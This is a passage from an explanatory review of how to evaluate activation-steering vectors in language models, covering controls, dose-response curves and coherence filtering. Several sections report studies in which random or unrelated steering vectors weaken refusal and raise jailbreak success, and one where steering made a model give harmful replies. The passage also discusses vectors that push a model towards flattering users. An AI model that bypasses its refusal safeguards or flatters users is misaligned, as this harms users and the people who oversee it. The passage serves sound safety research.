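Multiple-choice tests can still be useful for comparing methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors performed best on most sets of questions in both multiple-choice and free-text tests. However, the researchers built separate vectors from free-text answers for the free-text test, so their result shows that the ranking of methods carries over between formats, but not whether a particular vector does.

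Success on the question "(A) praise, (B) criticism" would therefore be weak evidence about how the praise vector affects the feedback the model writes. The vector could also fail on that question and still affect the feedback, as the sycophancy results show.

### A vector that favours the likelier answer

The effect might also depend on something other than meaning or symbols. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that vectors labelled "correct" or "safe" often track how probable the model already considers an answer. A model can express one answer in many ways, so they group together all the continuations that give the same answer and call the group an answer basin. The total probability of those continuations is the basin's mass. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$,

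$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \,:\, y \text{ gives answer } a} P(y \mid q).$$

On questions that a model usually gets right, the correct answer also has the most mass. A difference-of-means vector built from correct and wrong answers to those questions will therefore contain both the difference in correctness and the difference in mass. The researcher labels the vector "correct", but steering with it may just strengthen whichever answer already has the most mass. Yu and colleagues predict that, for two answers $a$ and $b$ with $m_q(a) > m_q(b)$, a positive dose raises the ratio $m_q(a)/m_q(b)$, regardless of which answer is correct.

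To see how this differs from the other explanations, suppose a question has two possible answers. One vector doubles the odds of the correct answer, another doubles the odds of the answer labelled A, and a third squares the odds of each answer, which makes the more likely answer even more likely.

| The vector favours | Correct answer starts at 80% | Correct answer starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89% | 33% |
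| The letter A | 89% if correct is A, 67% if B | 33% if correct is A, 11% if B |
| The likelier answer | 94% | 6% |

On questions the model usually gets right, the first and third vectors both look like vectors for correctness, and swapping the letters would not distinguish them. They differ only when the model initially prefers the wrong answer. Bigelow and colleagues predict the pattern in the first row if steering changes the model's prior belief, because steering would then shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever their starting value.

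Yu and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 4B, using questions about social bias from BBQ and about safety from SafetyBench. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones, using only questions where the model already preferred the correct answer. They then added the same vector on new questions and measured the change in the log-probability of each answer's full text, rather than its letter. The answer the model had already preferred gained more than the other, even when that answer was wrong.

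Probes gave related results in four models. Yu and colleagues trained some probes on questions where the correct answer had more mass and others on questions where it had less, labeling answers as correct or wrong in both cases. On three sets of questions, the first group chose the correct answer more often than a ranking by average log-probability per token, and the second group chose it less often. The researchers also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify the one with more mass. On school science questions, one such probe for Qwen2.5 7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the log-probability ranking.

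This evidence shows that a probe or vector can work on the usual tests by tracking the model's existing preferences, but not that most steering vectors work this way. Yu and colleagues report the reversal under steering in one small model, and they built the vector from questions where the model already preferred the correct answer. Adding an equal number of questions where it preferred the wrong answer might cancel that preference, much as averaging over answer keys cancelled the letters. If the resulting vector still favoured correct answers on questions the model tends to get wrong, that would be good evidence that it follows the answer's meaning.

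The same ambiguity can affect the praise vector. Chatbots tend to give encouraging feedback, so a vector that only strengthened the model's existing preference would also make most replies warmer. The researcher could check by choosing essays that the unsteered model criticises harshly. Those replies should become kinder if steering makes the model represent the user as wanting praise, but harsher if it only strengthens the model's existing preference.

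## Could any disturbance of the same size have the same effect?

A large steering vector pushes the residual stream away from the states that the later layers processed in training, so the behaviour that changes may be the one most easily disrupted. Researchers test this explanation by adding other vectors of the same size, and the result depends heavily on how they choose those vectors.

### How damage can pass for success

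A chatbot that can no longer find an essay's faults may still write pleasantries, because a friendly opening suits almost any essay. Its warmth score would then rise.

Length can mislead in a similar way. If the unsteered model writes 300 words with six criticisms and the steered model writes 150 words with three, the number of criticisms has halved because the response is shorter. The response is no kinder, since it still has two criticisms per 100 words.

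Broken text can earn a high score. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from several safety datasets and tested them on Tülu-3-8B, an open relative of Llama 3.1 8B. At a high dose, their strongest vector made the model refuse 99% of ordinary, harmless instructions, according to a second language model that classified the replies. But 99% of the replies were also degenerate, meaning that they repeated themselves or got stuck in a loop, so at least 98% were both refusals and degenerate. Counting every refusal as a success would have suggested almost perfect control, but Bodin and colleagues did not count degenerate replies as successes in their main score.

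### What random vectors do to refusal

Refusal is a habit that safety training adds to a model, so it is a natural place to look for fragility. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered several open models with random vectors while the models answered harmful requests. Without steering, the models refused every request. Random vectors raised the rate of compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. (Some summaries of the work quote 2–27%, but the abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* at the 2026 ICLR conference also gives 1–13%.)

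The largest test used 1,000 random vectors on 100 requests. Compliance averaged 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. Incoherent replies counted as safe, so gibberish didn't raise these figures. The doses were chosen to leave general knowledge largely intact, and in Llama accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%. A random vector can evidently change one behaviour while barely affecting MMLU accuracy. A good MMLU score, such as the one Panickssery and colleagues reported for their vectors, is therefore weaker evidence against disruption than it seems.

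Bodin and colleagues found that a random direction had almost no effect. The table compares it with their strongest refusal vector at the same moderate dose. They subtracted each vector on harmful requests to try to make the model comply, and added it on harmless requests to try to make the model refuse. Each row covers 100 prompts.

| Prompts and outcome | No steering | Random direction | Refusal vector | Degenerate replies with refusal vector |
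|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (HarmBench): complied | 3% | 4% | 80% | 1% |
| Harmful (StrongREJECT): complied | 1% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest): refused | 16% | 24% | 100% | 33% |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench): refused | 46% | 51% | 100% | 7% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca): refused | 1% | 1% | 99% | 39% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Bodin and colleagues' published tables, the random direction produced 4% or 5% compliance on HarmBench at every dose, close to Korznikov and colleagues' averages. With 100 requests and a starting rate of 3%, Bodin and colleagues couldn't distinguish that from no effect. Korznikov and colleagues could, because they started from zero and ran far more trials. Random vectors seem to change an occasional reply, while a vector built for refusal changes most of them. Disruption would be a serious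 rival explanation for a five-point effect, but a random direction of the same length produces far less than a 77-point change.

The random direction looks more powerful if a prompt counts as flipped when any dose changes the outcome without breaking the text. By this rule, Bodin and colleagues found that it flipped 12% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the harmless prompts that flipped resembled harmful requests, and only 2% of ordinary instructions flipped. A disturbance appears to have the most effect when the model is already close to changing its answer. The random control for the praise vector should therefore include middling essays, where the chatbot could respond with either encouragement or criticism.

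By the same rule, one labelled vector did no better than the random direction. Bodin and colleagues built it from Panickssery and colleagues' refusal examples, using the activations at the answer letter. It flipped 1.5% of the harmful prompts and 32% of the harmless ones, an average of 17%, compared with 18% for the random direction. More than half of the prompts produced degenerate text before a clean change. Without the random control, the 32% might have looked like a modest success.

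### Why a plain random direction is easy to beat

To make a norm-matched random control, a researcher draws a list of independent random numbers $g$ and rescales it to the length of the steering vector:

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector $r$ and any fixed direction averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical size is about 1/64, or 0.016. Even if ten directions mattered for warmth, on average only 10/4,096 of a random vector's squared length, or about 0.24%, would lie in them. The rest might lie in directions that the later layers barely use.

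A steering vector made from real activations points in a direction along which activations vary, so it can disturb the model more than a random vector of the same length. In Bodin and colleagues' tables, at a higher dose on HarmBench, the vectors built from data made between 36% and 100% of the replies degenerate, while the random vector of the same length made none degenerate.

So a harmless random vector doesn't prove that a steering vector is harmless. The best evidence against disruption here comes from the steering vector itself. It raised compliance on HarmBench to 80% at a dose where only 1% of replies were degenerate, and it made the model refuse more when Bodin and colleagues reversed its sign. General damage should not reduce refusal in one direction and increase it in the other. Raj's hallucination vector, by contrast, raised hallucination slightly whether Raj added or subtracted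 it, as we would expect from disruption.

### Controls that resemble the steering vector

A covariance-matched control corrects part of the mismatch. The researcher records activations on ordinary text and computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The control is then

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{\Sigma^{1/2} g}{\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} g \rVert}.$$

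The matrix $\Sigma^{1/2}$ stretches the random numbers along the directions where activations vary most. If ten directions account for half of the variance, these controls place roughly half of their squared length there, compared with 0.24% for plain random vectors. They are therefore much more likely to disturb something that the later layers use. The method works poorly if one or two directions account for most of the variance, because the controls then point nearly the same way and 48 of them provide little more information than one.

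Shuffling the labels preserves even more of the original procedure. The researcher pools the 200 praise-seeking and 200 criticism-seeking messages, randomly divides them into two new sets, and subtracts one set's average activation from the other's. The resulting vector uses the same texts, token position and layer as the praise vector, but the two sets no longer differ systematically in what the user wants. The vector's direction is close to a covariance-matched draw, except that the covariance comes from these messages instead of ordinary text.

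This control needs care because the averages of two random sets are usually close together. With 200 messages in each set, the difference between the averages is only about a tenth as long as a typical message's distance from the overall average ($\sqrt{2/200} = 0.1$). The researcher has to lengthen this difference to match the praise vector, which also magnifies any trace of the original labels. Suppose one set gets 110 praise-seekers and the other gets 90. The shuffled vector then contains a tenth of the original praise vector. If a typical message's distance from the average is three times the length of the praise vector, the random part is three times as long as that trace, and the shuffled vector has a cosine of about 0.32 with the praise vector. Putting exactly 100 messages of each kind in each set cancels the trace.

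The researcher might also test a vector for an unrelated concept, made with the same recipe by contrasting messages about the past with messages about the future, then rescaled to the same size. Shuffled vectors mix many accidental differences, while this one has a consistent meaning, so it tests whether adding any meaningful vector would make the replies warmer. Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison using 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, most of them for concepts with no obvious connection to refusal. These directions produced about as much compliance as random vectors, or up to four percentage points more, depending on the test. No single direction worked on more than half of the requests, but 668 of the 1,000 worked on at least five requests.

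Like plain random vectors, the shuffled-label vectors and the vector about the past can't test whether steering works by injecting words. Shuffling the labels removes the difference in vocabulary along with the difference in what users want, and there is no reason to expect a vector about the past to make "wonderful" more likely.

### How many random vectors are enough?

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the steering vector is just another draw from the same source as the controls. If so, it is equally likely to take any place when the researcher ranks all the vectors by their effect. With $m$ random vectors, of which $b$ have an effect at least as large as the steering vector's,

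$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With $m$ random control vectors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, which occurs when the steering vector has a larger effect than every control. With 48 controls, that is 1/49, or about 0.02. With three, it is 1/4, so a steering vector no different from the controls would still rank first a quarter of the time by chance.

| Random vectors | Smallest possible p | If one random vector matches or beats the steering vector |
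|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 48 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few random vectors. A researcher who tests three random vectors on 10,000 essays each can estimate the effects of those three precisely, but learns very little about what a fourth would do. The same limitation applies to the random controls in the experiments on users' goals and beliefs, described later.

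A large gap can be persuasive even with few controls, but that depends on how random effects are distributed. Suppose three random vectors give warmth scores of 3.9, 4.1 and 4.3, and the praise vector gives 8. The ranking alone gives a p-value of 0.25. If random effects follow a normal distribution, a score as extreme as 8 would have a probability below 0.01. Three vectors are too few to test that assumption, and the true distribution might include a few directions with very large effects. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoder directions varied widely in this way, which is a reason to use dozens of controls and report the whole spread.

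The controls must also go through the same selection as the steering vector. Suppose the researcher tries the praise vector at ten layers, reports the best one, and compares it with 48 random vectors at that layer only. If the vector had no special effect and the layers were independent, it would have a $1-(48/49)^{10}$, or about 19%, chance of ranking first in at least one layer, compared with 2% at a single layer. The researcher should instead compare it with each random vector at that vector's own best layer, and at its own best dose if the steering vector's dose was also selected.

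### How much quality steering costs

Direct measurements of damage complement random controls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. They also prompted two models for the same behaviours. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

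These averages cover all of Bas and Novak's trials, at doses from 1 to 20. Coherence fell as the dose rose, so the averages may include doses that nobody would choose in practice. Still, the behaviour scores alone would have shown little sign of a problem. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses sparse-autoencoder directions to match. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions while Auto Steer pushed them towards each of 14 styles. A language model scored the style and coherence of their reasoning, each on a scale up to 5.

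| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request for a style | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, style requested in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request for a style | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, style requested in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

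Prompting for the same styles didn't reduce accuracy, so the styles themselves can't explain the loss. In the worst case, an "educational" style in the smaller model, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the loss may reflect formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer. They also didn't test random vectors of the same size, so we can't tell whether these particular directions caused the loss or whether any vector of that size would have.

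Coherence is an imperfect measure of damage. In Sprejer and colleagues' results, less coherent replies were less accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.3. A reply can be fluent and still get the problem wrong. A better test of the praise vector would measure whether the steered model can still find faults, since that is the ability disruption is supposed to have impaired. The researcher could plant ten factual errors in an essay and ask the steered model to list them. If it still finds all ten but writes warmer feedback, a failure to find faults can't explain the warmth.

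### Changes in other behaviour

Steering can leave a model's abilities intact and still change how it behaves elsewhere. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first called SteeringControl, looked for off-target effects across seven areas, including hallucination, bias, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered three models towards a target in one area and measured the change on every test in the others. Their summary score is the root of the average squared change:

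$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\right)^2}.$$

If one test changes by 20 percentage points and three don't change, $E$ is 10, while the plain average would be 5. $E$ therefore gives more weight to large changes. It also counts improvements as well as losses.

Social behaviours such as flattery had the largest losses, up to 76%, while the score for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some changes had no consistent direction. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B agree more often with right-leaning ones.

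Siu and colleagues' filtering may explain why the small effect on reasoning seems to contradict Sprejer and colleagues' result. They normally rejected vectors that greatly changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter, off-target effects often more than doubled. Filtering this way removes some of the most disruptive vectors, so studies that do it understate how often steering causes damage.

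Off-target effects can also have a specific cause. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, which have no explicit connection to refusal. They measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

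General damage would be unlikely to strengthen refusal in some cases and weaken it in others. Li and colleagues therefore compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, a difference-of-means vector like Cheng and colleagues'. In five of the six models, the cosine between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector affected one kind of jailbreak. Jailbreaks became less successful with vectors that pointed partly towards refusal and more successful with those that pointed partly away. In the smallest model, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation. Removing the overlapping component reduced the off-target effect, which is evidence that the overlap helps cause that effect.

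Unrelated concepts can be misleading controls. A vector for openness, for example, might weaken refusal because it overlaps with the refusal direction, even if most disturbances of that size would do nothing. If a steering vector has no more effect than such a control, that may be because the two share a component. Researchers can reduce this risk by using many unrelated concepts and checking how much each one's vector overlaps with the steering vector.

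Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain every case, since Korznikov and colleagues found cosines near zero between it and the autoencoder directions that weakened refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes another possible route. It found that vectors for harmless aims, such as following instructions or writing in JSON (a data format), made jailbreaks more successful. Steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less probable and moved the model's internal states on harmful requests closer to those on harmless ones. An unintended effect, like an intended one, might therefore come from words or from a represented property of the request.

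### Can an off-target effect explain the intended one?

An off-target effect shows that a vector does more than its label describes, but the label may still be correct. The praise vector might change what the model represents about the user, while an unrelated component of the vector makes the model worse at arithmetic. To attribute the warmer feedback to disruption, the researcher would have to show that the damage that worsens arithmetic also makes replies warmer.

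Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether the two effects can be separated. Using vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, they searched for a single direction whose removal would restore refusal while preserving the intended effect. The table gives the average success rate of several kinds of jailbreak.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
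|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vectors reduced the harm only partly, while removing the learned direction eliminated most or all of it. Li and Kasneci report that the intended effects largely survived, so the vectors did not work by weakening refusal. In both Qwen models, the altered vectors made jailbreaks less successful than they had been without steering. The result does not show how the intended effects arise. The remaining part of a corrigibility vector might change a represented goal or promote the words of a compliant assistant.

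The vector's label predicts some apparent side effects. If steering makes the model represent the user as wanting praise, the model may also agree with more of the user's false claims, because a person who wants praise may not welcome correction. On a benchmark, this would count as an off-target loss of honesty, but it fits the representational explanation better than a drop in arithmetic accuracy does. This evidence isn't decisive, since a vector that promoted agreeable words could have the same effect.

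The absence of off-target effects is evidence against widespread damage, but it doesn't show whether steering acts through represented meaning or injected words, because Wang and colleagues' deliberately lexical vectors also left unrelated sentences almost unchanged.

When damage and the intended effect occur together, the researcher can match controls by damage instead of length. Suppose the praise vector raises warmth from 4 to 8 and lowers arithmetic accuracy by ten points. The researcher increases the dose of each covariance-matched control until it also lowers accuracy by ten points, even if the control is then longer than the praise vector. If these controls raise warmth only from 4 to 5, damage of that kind probably accounts for about one of the four points of added warmth. If they raise it to 7, most of the praise vector's apparent success could come from damage, even if a shorter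 random vector had little effect.

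## What does a dose-response curve show?

Both damage and the intended effect depend on the dose, so a result at a single dose is easy to misread. A researcher who reports that the praise vector raises warmth at a dose of 2 may have tried ten doses and kept the best one. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment at several doses, including negative ones, and plot the behaviour against the dose. If warmth rises smoothly at positive doses and drops below its starting point at negative ones, the effect probably didn't come from a lucky choice of dose.

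As with the refusal vectors, an effect that reverses with the sign of the dose is also evidence against general damage. For a score $f(\alpha)$, the researcher can separate the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the dose from the part that doesn't:

$$\text{reversible} = \frac{f(\alpha) - f(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{one-way} = \frac{f(\alpha) + f(-\alpha)}{2} - f(0).$$

Suppose warmth is 4 without steering, 7 at a dose of 2 and 3 at a dose of −2. The reversible effect is then 2 points and the one-way effect is 1 point. The one-way effect can reflect the limits of the scale as well as damage, because a score near its maximum has more room to fall than to rise.

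Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. Braun used a steerability score from Tan and colleagues, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 1 could mean that every question moves by 1 logit per unit of dose, or that two thirds move by 2 and the rest move by 1 in the wrong direction, so Braun also reports the share that move the wrong way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026) argue that some of this variation is unavoidable. They argue that two vectors can align equally well with a concept and still affect the same input differently, because the rest of each vector brings in other concepts.

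Some researchers also plot a probe's score against the strength of the steered behaviour. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) did this for simulated players in a lottery game, and took the steady change in probe score as support for the intervention. But adding $\alpha v$ to the stream changes the score of a linear probe at that layer by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the probe's weights, so the score changes steadily with the dose whenever $w \cdot v$ isn't zero, even if no later layer uses what the probe reads.

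### A clean curve from word bias

Suppose the praise vector does nothing except add 1 logit per unit of dose to "wonderful", which starts 2 logits behind its only rival, "decent". The probability of "wonderful" is then

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2-\alpha}}.$$

| Dose | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "wonderful" | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

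The curve is smooth and reversible, although the vector carries no information about the user. Its S shape comes from the softmax. Each unit of dose adds the same amount to the log-odds, which changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

Word bias can also produce a curve that rises and then falls. If the vector adds $b_t$ logits per unit of dose to word $t$, then

$$\frac{d \log p_t}{d\alpha} = b_t - \sum_s p_s b_s.$$

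A word becomes more probable as long as its boost exceeds the average boost across all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the dose, because probability moves towards the most strongly boosted words. Suppose "good" starts at 10% and gains 1 logit per unit of dose, "wonderful" starts at 1% and gains 2, and all other words gain nothing.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
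|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 10% | 22% | 34% | 29% | 15% |
| "Wonderful" | 1% | 6% | 25% | 58% | 82% |
| Either word | 11% | 28% | 59% | 87% | 98% |

"Good" peaks at a dose of 2 without any damage to the model, while the total for both words keeps rising. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves a general version of this result for a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of most individual words peak and then decline.

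Experiments on eleven real models mostly showed the same patterns, with more exceptions for whole concepts than for single words. To measure a concept, the researchers used a language model as a judge of whether each steered text expressed it, and told the judge to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the score rose early because the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter prompt removed most of that rise. A smooth curve from a permissive judge may therefore show little more than how often related words appear.

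Deliberate word bias can control real text in the same way. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) changed only the model's logits, not its internal states. They used labelled texts to score how typical each token is of a reading level. At each step, they added a constant to the logits of the higher-scoring half of the model's 100 most probable next tokens. According to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B's text matched the intended one of three reading levels 65% of the time with a constant of 1 and 85% with a constant of 1.5. Larger constants lowered the rate. Asking for the level in the prompt achieved only 37%.

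The effect also depended on which score each token received. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points, and using the scores for advanced text when the target was elementary text lowered it from 92% to 10%. Word bias can therefore depend on the dose and the right labels, and it can work in opposite directions. The chosen words still enter the context for the rest of the reply, so they may change what the model represents later, as "To" did at the start of a mathematical solution.

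### Steering as a change in belief

Bigelow and colleagues offer the most developed argument that a dose-response curve reflects a change in belief. They combine the dose $m$ with the number $N$ of examples in the prompt that answer as a given persona would:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $b$ is the model's initial leaning towards or away from the persona, $a$ is the effect of one unit of dose, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the effect of the examples grows. Because $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

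The researchers fitted the four constants to average answer probabilities, using up to 128 examples. The personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The formula predicted results at doses left out of the fitting about as well in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B as in the smaller Llama model, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas the model already tended to adopt.

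The formula also accounts for sudden shifts in behaviour. The model switches to the persona's answers when the log-odds cross zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

With invented values of $a = 1$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the switch takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at a dose of 2 and 4 at a dose of 4. The log-odds change gradually, but the probability changes quickly near the crossing point, so a slightly higher dose or a few more examples can seem to change the model's behavior suddenly. The predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in Qwen.

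This curve can arise without a belief. With 16 examples in the prompt, the invented values give log-odds of $m - 2$, the same curve as for "wonderful". Bigelow and colleagues derive the term $am$ by assuming that the model stores the concept as a direction and that a linear classifier along this direction gives the model's belief. If we replace the classifier with the difference between two words' unembedding rows, the same algebra describes a word bias. Examples and steering also add together in the log-odds, but this is weak evidence for a belief, because two unrelated contributions to an answer's logit would add just as two influences on one belief would.

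Bigelow and colleagues set the belief in a persona equal to something observable, the probability of the answer that the persona would give. The even split between "Yes" and "No" answers described earlier is better evidence for the representational explanation, because it means the vector's effect depended on the meaning of each statement. The vector could still carry an instruction to answer as a psychopath would, or a tendency to endorse callous statements, and either would fit the formula. The experiment also concerns the character the model adopts, so it provides no direct evidence about how a model represents its user.

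The formula holds only over a limited range of doses, roughly −3 to 3 for the darker personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. Outside these ranges, agreement with the persona moved towards 50%, even after many examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests a reason. As the dose grows without limit, the final normalisation shrinks everything except the vector, so the logits stop depending on the prompt. A model that gives the same answer to every question would match the persona half the time.

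### When researchers count only coherent replies

Large doses also affect which replies a researcher can score. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a vector from one narrow task can make a model harmful in general. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's, and added the difference to the original model at its first 16 layers. GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of replies to 313 harmful requests, and replies above 50 out of 100 passed.

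| Dose | Coherent replies | Coherent and harmful | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 13% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The number of coherent harmful replies peaked at 117, or 37% of the total, at a dose of 2.5. Cao and colleagues point out that the later fall to zero doesn't mean the model became safe again, because almost all the replies at a dose of 5 were broken. One reply at that dose began with formatting markers instead of an answer.

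At a dose of 3, the harmful share is 13% if we divide by all the replies and 63% if we divide by only the coherent ones. The 63% figure describes a selected sample. Suppose a chatbot gives warm replies to 20 essays out of 100 and critical replies to the other 80. A large dose turns 70 of the critical replies and 5 of the warm ones into gibberish, perhaps because long criticisms have more places to go wrong. The rest are unchanged, so 15 of the 25 coherent replies are warm. The warm share has risen from 20% to 60%, although no reply has become warmer.

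Comparing each surviving reply with the unsteered reply to the same essay would show this, because the unsteered model was also warm about those 15 essays. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered model gave almost no harmful replies, so selection can't explain the steered model's harmful replies. The vector did change the model's behaviour on those requests. But we can't extend the 63% to the 250 requests that received incoherent replies.

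Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours and found that the score for the intended trait usually rose at low doses and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined steadily. A few formatting behaviours kept improving at higher doses. If a researcher reports only the peak trait score, readers can't tell how much coherence and relevance the model had lost at that dose.

### What one unit of dose means

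The same dose can change a model's activations more with one vector than with another, which makes some controls hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues made a second vector from a model trained on secure code. With this vector at a dose of 3 in layers 22 to 25, all 313 replies were coherent and none were harmful. But it may not be a well-matched control for the insecure-code vector, because they didn't give the two vectors equal lengths and the secure-code vector may have changed the activations less.

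One natural unit of dose is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of example texts. Adding a difference-of-means vector at a dose of 1 moves the average criticism-seeking activation exactly to the average praise-seeking one. Another unit is the length of the residual stream, which can be very different. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied a model whose residual stream had an average length of 244 to 391 at the steered layers, while the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A dose of one stream length would have been about seven times as large as the difference between the two sets.

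Xenos and colleagues set the dose as a fraction of the stream's length at each token, which makes layers and models easier to compare. But equal fractions can have different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the stream in one small model had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Doses scaled to these lengths were about 2.5 times as large at the later layer, and the paper attributes the collapse in coherence there to this difference.

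Even at one layer, a dose does two things at once. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the turn towards the steering vector from the change in the stream's length. If the stream has length $r$ and a cosine of $c$ with the vector's direction, adding $\alpha$ units in that direction gives

$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{r'}.$$

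For a stream of length 10 that starts at right angles to the vector:

| Units added | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the vector | 27° | 45° | 63° | 76° |
| New length | 11.2 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 41.2 |

As the dose grows, each added unit turns the stream less, while the stream's length keeps increasing. A behavioural curve can therefore level off because the stream has little further to turn, regardless of what the model represents. The same dose also turns the stream by different amounts at different tokens, because longer streams turn less. Adding 5 units to a stream of length 20, for example, turns it only 14°.

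Aparin and Gaintseva tested the roles of direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of the activations did almost as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance. They then fixed the cosine with the steering vector at 0.7 and varied the length. Making the activations 20% longer than the original changed the intended behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but lowered perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8. They steered each model at only one depth, so the relative importance of direction and length may differ at other depths. Still, two vectors at the same nominal dose can have similar effects on behaviour and very different effects on fluency.

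Comparing vectors at equal coherence avoids the need to choose a unit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the doses that put each method's average coherence just above and just below a target, then estimates the trait score at the target.

### Several curves on the same doses

A more informative experiment measures several outcomes at every dose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes close, plotting two measures of how far steering moved the activations alongside the quality and length of the text. For the praise vector, the researcher would plot warmth and essay marks, the probability of praise words, coherence, and accuracy on arithmetic. The researcher would also test random vectors of the same length at the same doses.

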